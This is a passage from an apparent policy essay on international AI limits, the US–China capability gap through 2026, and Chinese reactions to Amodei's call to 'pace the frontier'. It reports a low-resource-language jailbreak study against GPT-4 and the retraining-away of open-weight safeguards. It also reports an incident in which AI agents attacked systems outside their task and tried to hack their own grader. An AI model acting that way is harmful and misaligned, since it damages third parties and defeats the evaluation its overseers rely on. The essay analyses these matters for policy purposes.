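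O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) comes closest to proposing an explicit exchange. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with states that accepted the same safety rules, and keep others from undercutting those rules. The offer to share benefits resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of help with peaceful nuclear energy. It has the same weakness unless members deliver help early, because a country that had turned away data centres for ten years could not easily recover the investment if the benefits never came.

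### Does spreading capability spread danger?

A donor may fear that helping more countries build AI will also help more people misuse it. There is precedent for this fear in nuclear aid, since India made the plutonium for its first bomb in a reactor that Canada had supplied. The usual reply is that using AI differs from developing it at the frontier. A hospital in Ghana, for example, needs a reliable model that works in its patients' languages, but it doesn't need to train the world's most powerful model.

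A pool of chips for ordinary use is much smaller than one for frontier training, but it can reproduce the frontier of a few years earlier. Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced plans in 2025 to install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa. That was less than 2 per cent of the number in the largest American data centres, and too few to compete at the frontier. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was among the world's best at the end of 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours. The same run would take about 39 days on 3,000 comparable chips. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, limits on pool size will only delay the spread of that ability.

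Releasing the weights makes the distinction even less clear, because the recipient needs no training run. The panel found that developers of open-weight models have almost no ability to prevent misuse, since others can retrain the models to remove their safeguards. It also said these models give countries more control, because sensitive data can stay in the country. An agreement that barred the release of the most capable weights would address the danger, but it would deprive developing countries of the kind of help they have actually received. They would have good reason to ask in exchange for guaranteed access to hosted models and a say in when a company may cut them off.

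Other kinds of capacity-building carry much less risk, and some make everyone safer. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data. GPT-4 complied with 79 per cent of the requests in at least one of those languages, but refused almost all of them in English. GPT-4 is old, but the panel found in 2026 that models still produce unsafe outputs more readily in such languages. Anyone with a translation program can exploit weak safeguards in Zulu, so paying South Africans to test models in Zulu also protects Americans.

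The case for separating use from frontier development is strong for testing, training and supervised access to models, and reasonable for modest pools of chips. It is weakest for unrestricted release of the most capable models' weights. Donors who cite proliferation as a reason to withhold all of these are probably protecting some other interest.

### China as follower, leader and sponsor

China trails the United States in frontier AI but has more computing power than all the remaining countries combined. It appears beside the Group of 77 at the UN as a fellow developing country, and it is the host of WAICO in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", in the words of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres, who attended, called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative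 on AI governance.

China gains from sponsoring these demands. When the Group of 77 objects to restrictions on technology flows, more than 130 countries lend support to China's complaint that the American controls are containment. Countries that build on Chinese models may also adopt Chinese standards and later buy Chinese services. But the other members have their own reasons to object, because the January 2025 rule would have capped most of them and the November 2026 rule names Indonesia and Brazil, both founders of WAICO.

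China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, so it offers developing countries models, training and standards. Song Haitao, who heads a Shanghai research institute and sits on the UN panel, told the Geneva meeting that China was building developing countries' capacity through the UN and that open-source AI gave them a route suited to local needs (speech summarised in 王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). Once an open model exists, sharing it costs its developer little and weakens American companies that charge for theirs, but the model is just as useful to a programmer in Kampala.

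A better test of China's sincerity is whether it would accept, where it leads, the duties it urges on the United States. It has offered 5,000 training places but no fixed payments, and it restricts exports of rare-earth technology, where it is ahead. China received money from the ozone treaty's fund as a developing country. If states shared the cost of a $3 billion AI fund in proportion to their computing power in the largest clusters, the United States would owe $2.25 billion, China $450 million and all other countries together $300 million. China would then have to choose whether to be counted as a recipient or a contributor.

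## How proposed AI limits would change the gap between states, 2023 to 2026

A limit would freeze the gap at whatever size it is when the limit starts. Estimates of the gap between the United States and China in 2026 range from under two months to about nine.

The research institute Epoch AI scores AI models on an index that combines many tests, known as benchmarks. The index uses the models' results to estimate how hard each benchmark is, and gives more credit for doing well on harder ones. On this index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

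A single release can change the gap substantially. In Epoch AI's later scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 on 23 April 2026, when the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.0. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, while the best American model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. The gap fell from 10.7 points to 5.2 in twelve weeks, so a halt in April would have frozen about twice as large a gap as a halt in July. Each score could be off by about three points.

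Newspapers usually report the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) described the 2.7 per cent in Stanford's AI Index as near parity. According to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analysts found a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's April figure was lower. The three figures evidently come from different rankings.

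A percentage gap, unlike a lag in months, also depends on where the scale starts. Epoch AI set its scale by giving one older model 130 points and another 150. On that scale, the July gap of 5.2 points is 3 per cent of the leader's score. If Epoch AI had given the same two models 30 and 50 points, the gap would be 8 per cent.

The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked only two months behind. In one mathematics contest, it scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to stay ahead, but its figure is the more reliable of the two because it committed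 to its list of tests in advance.

Other comparisons give different lags for particular skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind in cyberattack skills. Through most of 2025, the lag for open-weight models had been six to ten months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models on such tasks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on a rival index that gives more weight to short coding tasks and work by AI agents.

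These lags all measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Under a ceiling, the lag that matters is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would need about 11 months to match Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 but restricted to selected users. Anthropic's staff had been using it for six weeks before the announcement, so comparisons of released models can also understate the lead.

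The gap is far wider in training compute than in scores. Epoch AI's speculative estimates for two 2025 models are 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, from the American company xAI, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Grok 4 used 33 times as much compute and scored about three points higher. GPT-5 scored higher than both with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's compute, so training compute is a poor guide to ability.

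By late November 2026 there were signs that the gap might widen again. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the new American rule on rented chips and American companies' efforts to stop distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one) had delayed Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

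### A worked example

Suppose the leader scores 160 on an index like Epoch AI's and gains 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI measured at the frontier from September 2024. A follower that is seven months behind and gains at the same pace scores about 152, because seven-twelfths of 14 is about 8. The table shows where the two would stand a year later.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
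| No limit, speeds unchanged | 174 | 166 | 8 |
| Halt | 160 | 152 | 8 |
| Ceiling at 160 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Both halve their speed | 167 | 159 | 8 |
| Only the leader halves its speed | 167 | 166 | 1 |
| Technology denial cuts the follower to 10 points a year | 174 | 162 | 12 |
| No limit, and the leader doubles its speed | 188 | 166 | 22 |

Under the ceiling, the trailing state catches up after seven months. If export controls slow its progress to 10 points a year, catching up takes nearly ten months.

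When both sides halve their speed, the gap stays at 8 points, but the follower needs 14 months to cover those 8 points, twice as long as before. A Chinese official could then correctly complain that the agreement had doubled the American lead in months, and an American official could correctly reply that the lead in points had not changed.

If the leader alone slows down, the follower closes the gap by 7 points a year and catches up in about 14 months. Denial widens the gap by 4 points a year.

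The last row reverses the usual argument about a halt. A leader might double its speed if its models took over much of the research on their successors. Without a limit the follower would then be 22 points behind after a year, so a halt that kept it 8 points behind would be a relative gain. In general, the gap after *t* years without a limit is

*G* + (*a* − *b*)*t*,

where *G* is the gap today, *a* is the leader's yearly gain and *b* is the follower's. A halt keeps the gap at *G*. It therefore favours the follower if *a* is larger than *b*, and the leader if *b* is larger than *a*.

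The freeze objection depends on the gap closing without a limit, and projections differ on whether it would. scaling01 fitted trends to individual companies and found that Anthropic was gaining 18 points a year, or 25 with Mythos Preview included. Z.AI was gaining 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot about 14 each. At those rates, Anthropic's lead over Z.AI would grow by 2 to 9 points a year, but Z.AI would gain about 2 points a year on OpenAI. The trend lines for the two countries never meet on Epoch AI's index, while on the rival index Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027.

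### What breaks the arithmetic

Followers copy leaders, so a follower's speed depends partly on the leader's, which the example ignores. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that one should instead ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels.

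Suppose 6 of the follower's 14 points a year come from copying, and this part shrinks in proportion when the leader slows down. If the leader halves its speed, the follower drops to 11 points a year. It then gains 4 points a year on the leader and catches up in two years, rather than the 14 months it would need at full speed. American critics of a slowdown who assume that China would continue at full speed therefore overstate the risk, though nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from copying.

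The leader could also slow down and block copying at the same time. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and American companies can act against it. If the leader halves its speed and such measures hold the follower to 10 points a year, the follower catches up in two years and eight months. At 7 points a year, it never catches up. An American who worries about accidents could see this as a way to slow down without being overtaken, while a Chinese official could see it as a way for the United States to keep its whole lead with half the effort.

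Copying could also undercut the American chip controls, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). But if the controls and the blocks on copying both hold, they could slow the follower by more than the 4 points a year in the example. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would improve half as fast and the gap would grow by 7 points a year.

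Unequal chip stocks matter even during a halt in training new models. Counting only the largest known clusters, the United States has about five times as much computing power as China. During a halt, American companies could use their extra computing power to run more copies of existing models for more customers. When the halt ended, they could also start larger training runs on the first day. The halt would then only have postponed a wider gap. If the leader gained 28 points a year after the halt and the follower 14, the gap would grow from 8 points to 22 within a year.

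A fixed end date makes such a rush more likely. Finke warns that developers who are confident a limit will lapse can spend the final months preparing to speed up, and that negotiators might have to restrict those preparations too. A halt that covered training but let states build unlimited data centres would favour whichever side could buy more chips, and export controls would stop China from buying as many.

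Secret AI development during a halt could help either side. A follower that gained 7 points a year this way would draw level in 14 months, and a leader that gained at the same rate would double its lead in that time.

Real progress is less steady than the example's 14 points a year. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months in 2026. At the example's rate, gaining 8 points would take seven months. The example is therefore a better guide to whether a limit would widen or narrow the gap than to how many months that would take.

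### A cap that takes models away

The best-known proposals limit training compute, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure an AI system's intelligence. Miotti (2023) drafted one of the first, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, while working at Conjecture, an AI company in London. Each party would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and regulate those above 10²¹. The draft would also ban human-level AI, however little computation it needs.

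This ceiling is far below the leader's level. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 21 times the cap. OpenAI would have had to switch GPT-4 off, and the United States would have lost much of its lead at once. In the worked example, a ceiling of 150 would bring the leader down by 10 points and the follower by 2. A trailing state could hardly object that such a treaty froze the gap, though it might still object that the treaty stopped everyone from developing a useful technology.

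Some inequality would remain because the cap limits the size of a training run, not the number of chips. The state with more chips could still run more models below the cap. It could also restart faster if an international agency lifted the cap, which the draft allows once the agency has "compelling evidence" that it can build the most advanced AI safely. Miotti expects better methods to make smaller training runs dangerous, so the parties would review the thresholds every year and lower them over time. An article on sharing the benefits of safe AI commits the parties only to collaborate in good faith, which is as vague as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise to negotiate disarmament. Unlike that treaty, though, the draft would require every party to give up the same systems.

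### A halt that leaves models in use

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) also set the upper threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people until it is safe. Their draft would ban new training runs above the threshold, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and exempt smaller runs from both requirements.

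The main difference from Miotti's treaty is that states could keep using AI they already had. xAI could keep Grok 4, at an estimated 500 times the threshold, and DeepSeek could keep R1, at four times, but neither company could train another model above the threshold, so the limit would in effect be a halt for the United States and China.

The draft agreement would tighten the halt by restricting research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, after five or six years any developer could use a permitted run to match a model trained with 500 times the computation the threshold allows. The draft would restrict this research because it would also lead to the AI that the agreement exists to prevent, but the restriction would close off the follower's main route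 to catching up under a compute cap.

Even so, Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". In a narrow sense the United States would keep its lead, because American companies would still have the stronger models and most of the chips. But it would give up the chance to turn a lead of some months into a decisive one. That loss would be large if *a* would have been much greater than *b*, and small if Chinese developers were about to catch up anyway.

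China would gain status and perhaps better access to chips. China and the United States would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. The draft aims its export controls mainly at states that stay outside the agreement, so China would go from the chief target of chip controls to one of the two states in charge of them. But Chinese chips, like American ones, would have to sit in monitored facilities. The draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside those facilities. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they would have inspectors look for existing chips as well as count new ones. They rely on intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews to detect forbidden research. The interviews would be with the few thousand or tens of thousands of people who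 have the skills to do such research.

The draft is harder on other countries, because those without a frontier model could not train one, while the United States and China would keep theirs. This resembles an entry ban, except that the leaders would also have to stop, as Trivedi had wanted the nuclear powers to do in 1967. Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If they worked towards superintelligence, they could face sanctions and then action to disrupt the work. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The ozone treaty also combined trade restrictions with help, and China and India joined only once the offer of help was firm. India or Brazil would have good reason to ask for a firm offer here too.

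Scher and colleagues defend this pressure on outsiders by arguing that others would soon catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The argument is sound if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but if it isn't, the draft mostly protects two countries from competition.

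### How a limit ends

The halt in the MIRI draft would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. For a trailing state, an open-ended halt is much worse than one that ends on a known date. Finke examines how a cap on training compute should end, assuming that the NATO countries and China have signed and that the United States is about seven months ahead.

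Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This default protects the follower, because the leader cannot preserve its advantage by rejecting every condition.

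Finke also points out that a compute cap would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models. Suppose these account for half of the 14 points a year. A leader already at the cap slows to 7 points a year, while a follower below it continues at 14 if it can get the chips. The gap closes in about 14 months, as it does when only the leader slows down. Once both are at the cap, the side with better researchers pulls ahead. A compute cap without a ban on research therefore helps the follower at first but does not guarantee it equality.

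A party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke's main worry is a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the members. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when the outsider started building could be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. The clause therefore helps keep outsiders behind. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out, and a trailing member that had misjudged the deal would be bound for the full five years.

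### Two opposite suspicions

Chinese commentators suspect that Americans want AI limits because the United States is ahead, while some American analysts suspect that China favours arms control for AI because it is behind. McBride and Thierer's warning that other countries would use a limit to catch up rests on similar reasoning. Critics can also point to April 2018, when China told a UN meeting in Geneva that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, noted that China defined such weapons so narrowly that a ban might have covered little of what its armed forces were likely to build. This is good evidence that China preferred a limit that would barely restrict it, but weaker evidence that it did so because it was behind, since leading states also prefer limits that barely restrict them.

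Earlier trailing states proposed limits that would have hurt the leader more. The Soviet Union called for a ban on atomic bombs in 1946, when it had none, and Japan proposed equal navies in 1934. In the worked example, a follower gains most from a ceiling at or below the leader's level, or from a slowdown that binds only the leader. Americans have reason to be suspicious if China asks for either. They have no such reason if China accepts a halt while 8 points behind, unless it expects to fall further back or plans to cheat.

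The Chinese suspicion of a freeze applies to other limits. A halt would preserve the American lead if China would otherwise have closed it, and so would a general slowdown combined with export controls and blocks on copying. The suspicion does not apply to Miotti's treaty, which would take more from American companies than from Chinese ones. Both suspicions can be reasonable, because Chinese officials who fear a freeze and American officials who fear being overtaken usually have different limits in mind.

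States can also object to the same limit if they disagree about what would happen without it. The next table shows what an 8-point gap becomes after one year.

| Expected yearly gains | No limit | Halt | Who does better under the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 14, follower 18 | 4 | 8 | Leader |
| Leader 14, follower 14 | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| Leader 28, follower 14 | 22 | 8 | Follower |

A Chinese official who believes the first row and an American who believes the last will both reject the halt, because each thinks it would stop progress their country was about to make. If their expectations were reversed, both would think the halt favored their country. Confidence on both sides is therefore a bigger obstacle to a halt than the gap itself, and recent figures can encourage either side, since an American could point to the 10.7-point gap of April 2026 and a Chinese official to the 5.2-point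 gap of July.

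## China's response to American proposals to slow AI, 2026

The American proposals to slow AI reached China during a dispute over copying. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors. They did not set a date for slowing down.

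On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models by distillation. China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day in a statement that Xinhua carried. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies use it on Chinese models. It called the accusation further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony and a monopoly on computing power. But it noted that the two presidents had agreed to open talks on AI between their governments. It said China would join the talks on equal terms, and would retaliate if Washington used distillation as a pretext for holding Chinese companies back.

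Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

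His plan had three steps, which did not have to come strictly in order. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access, which Anthropic committed to at once. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The United States and other democracies would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

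The Chinese objection rests on two positions that Amodei took together. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him accepting that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and, as Stan reported, to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He expected pacing to give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". Jake Sullivan had used nearly the same words shortly before the first chip controls of 2022.

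### Who replied

The people who answered had very different authority to speak for China.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Standing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Global Times editorial | State-run newspaper | Called the essay a "Cold War playbook" |
| 14 September | Guo Jiakun | Foreign Ministry spokesman | Warned against "fearmongering"; did not discuss pace |
| 14 to 16 September | Xiang Ligang, Ma Jihua and others | Analysts whom Global Times chose to quote | Saw containment or self-interest |
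| 2 December | Gao Wen | Government adviser | Opposed a general slowdown; would restrict some systems |
| 8 December | Mao Ning | Foreign Ministry spokeswoman | Neither accepted nor refused a global pause |

Only Guo and Mao spoke for the government, and neither rejected a slowdown outright. Guo said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest. In Qi's version, he added that all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI.

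The Commerce Ministry probably never commented on the essay. Stan reported that the ministry had called it "further proof" of American technological hegemony, but the ministry had used that phrase about the distillation charges on 9 September, before the essay appeared. The mistake makes the official reply look harsher than it was.

### The charge of containment

Global Times wrote in its editorial that the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the editorial's conclusion that the real purpose was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, pointed out that Amodei wanted China to cooperate on pacing while he also wanted Washington to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models, and openly hoped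 to widen the American lead.

Xiang described the plan accurately, but Amodei had openly set out both parts of it in the same essay. The parts depend on each other. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would catch up, so the United States would keep its lead only if something slowed China too. Until there is an agreement with China, the plan relies on export controls and measures against distillation to slow Chinese companies. A Chinese official could fairly conclude that the plan leaves China in second place whether or not it cooperates.

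Outside evaluators and limits on the rate of progress would burden American developers but not Chinese ones, so the safety rationale for the American proposals is not necessarily a pretext.

Other critics suspected a commercial motive, which People's Daily Online alleged in the headline of *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a report reprinted from Global Times. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that the company also gains if people believe that AI will settle national security and the future of civilisation, because an AI company then becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

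Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls, because they hold back its competitors. Its interest in a slowdown is less clear. Qi quotes JPMorgan analysts, who found that the United States still led in capability while China competed on cost, openness and distribution. If the best models improved more slowly, customers would have less reason to pay extra for them, and the cheaper Chinese models would gain.

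Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, asked: if the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The two governments could exchange accident reports and testing methods without trading chips. Agreeing on a limit to what models can do would be much harder, because China would want to know whether it could still buy the hardware to reach that limit.

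### Whether the leader would slow down too

Ma Jihua complained that companies that find it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. Li Yong went further and called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

Anthropic's earlier paper on locking in the American lead provides some evidence for this, because the company warned there that the window of opportunity might not stay open for long. The timing also fits, since Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 had halved the gap on Epoch AI's index in July. But the timing fits Amodei's explanation equally well, because he dated the acceleration of AI research to the same summer. If AI was starting to speed up its own development, the leader stood to pull further ahead, so a company that cared only about its position would have had little reason to ask for a slower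 pace just then.

Ma also had the order wrong. American companies would slow down first and China last, if at all. But one can question how much the Americans have given up so far. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law under which a company might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). If it finished four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, and its human researchers could keep working through them. Most estimates put the American lead at several months, so this is a small sacrifice.

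Anthropic has bound itself first, though lightly, and Chinese companies also have no way to check whether it is keeping to the terms. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, but the example Amodei gave of a suitable evaluator was METR, an American non-profit. Anthropic's Chinese rivals therefore have to trust an American organisation's word.

Ma predicted that no company would really slow down. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Amodei have since said that their companies slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. Kanchwala (2026) reports these statements in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post. Nobody outside the companies can yet say how large the slowdown was.

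Even if Ma is right, his prediction is an argument for an enforceable agreement. In a blog post of 13 September, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he expected AI to match his skill at writing low-level code for chips within six months to a year. He reasoned that if he slacked off or sabotaged the work, other companies' models would still improve and end his career. He felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Someone in his position would lose by stopping alone but might gain if everyone stopped.

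Liu nevertheless distrusted the people calling for restraint. He invited readers to guess what society would become "if Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI forever", and said that developers should supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply. He was making the freeze objection outside any negotiation. He works for a competitor, but he was writing for Chinese readers on a personal blog, and he admitted much that his employer is unlikely to have chosen to publish. The fear of permanent American control seems sincere among at least some of the engineers, however the state press uses it.

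### Development first

Gao Wen said in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount", but he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Amodei, who wants speed limits on recursive self-improvement but not a halt to training, is worried about some of the same systems.

Gao and Amodei disagree about when to act. Gao would restrict a system because of what it might do, which assumes that somebody can recognise the danger in time. Xue Lan, the discussion's moderator and dean of the Tsinghua institute where Xiao works, cautioned that developers of the most advanced models might get no warning before a model exceeded its limits. If he is right, a rule that applies only to systems with recognised dangers will sometimes come too late. Amodei would make companies wait after every large advance, even if nobody had found a problem.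 This would allow time to look for one, but it would also delay harmless models.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the same forum that evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, should set the pace of AI. He cited civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with steady innovation. This example supports his case for relying on evidence much better than his case for relying on markets. In March 2019 China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, and American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months, although Boeing and many airlines badly wanted it back in service. Aviation regulators routinely make companies wait for evidence, which is close to what Amodei is asking for.

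China's preference for development seems sincere. The News International reports that the latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of China's main strategies for growth, and that local governments are offering AI businesses funding and cheaper rent. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and does not want to endanger it after years of narrowing the gap. A government spending on this scale would probably resist a general slowdown even if it were ahead.

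### The same objection in Washington

American politicians raised their own version of the objection to freezing the AI gap in the same week as the Chinese press. On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the competitive edge to China. He thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said AI companies should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. President Trump had already played down calls for government intervention, saying "whoever wins AI, wins".

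Johnson was objecting to something Amodei had not proposed. Amodei had ruled out a halt to training, and he wanted export controls to keep China from overtaking. He told the American broadcaster CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. Johnson's argument is stronger against the second step of the plan, in which companies in democratic countries would limit their own progress before China had agreed to anything.

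The administration mainly opposes going slower, and has not opposed every kind of oversight. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry.

Qi's article presents the American calls to slow down and the refusals to stop as two forms of the same effort to contain China. Ma and Li both took this view. It is hard to disprove, because if Americans who want to slow down and those who want to go faster are all trying to contain China, nothing they say about speed can reveal their purpose. The two camps do both support keeping a lead over China. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's Commerce Ministry, made a better point when he accused Americans of assuming that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Johnson and Ma both made that assumption, Johnson about China and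 Ma about American companies.

### Shared concern without a shared limit

While the press on both sides traded these accusations, Chinese officials were writing about many of the dangers that worried Amodei. In the week after his essay, China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, the use of frontier models in cyberattacks, and recursive self-improvement. The head of the Ministry of State Security had also called for faster work on "preventing and managing AI security risks". Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, told The Guardian that there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

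In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay's view of the size of the danger was closer to Amodei's than Trump's was. Two months earlier, Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "hoax".

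An essay in Qiushi is a good guide to what the Party's leaders allow officials to discuss, but it is not a policy. The framework goes further by setting out which risks the state expects Chinese developers to manage. Neither commits China to stop developing AI at any level of capability. Leia Wang of Carnegie describes the country's regulation as a series of specific rules, which began with a register of algorithms in 2022 and shifted this year from the content AI systems produce to the actions they take. China still has no comprehensive AI law, though Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one.

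The two presidents' agreements also concern communication. After Trump received Xi in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed as a hotline. As of early December, it was unclear whether either was operating. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve the dispute over chips. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who might have carried the AI talks forward, do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting there.

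The incident mechanism cannot do much until the two sides agree on what an incident is. Gong urged them to align their definitions and decide which events a country must report. The swarm that alarmed Amodei shows why this is difficult. It hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so a government would not have had to report it under a rule limited to serious harm, but would have under a rule covering AI systems that attack targets outside their task. The broader definition would give earlier warning but require companies to reveal more about the systems they are testing.

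Even a working hotline would not limit what either country builds. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up theirs in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit the number of their strategic missiles until 1972. They signed a partial nuclear test ban within weeks of the hotline agreement, so talks of this kind can quickly lead to a narrow limit when both governments already want one. Wang doubts that either China or the United States is prepared for a real loss of control over AI.

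### The exchange of December

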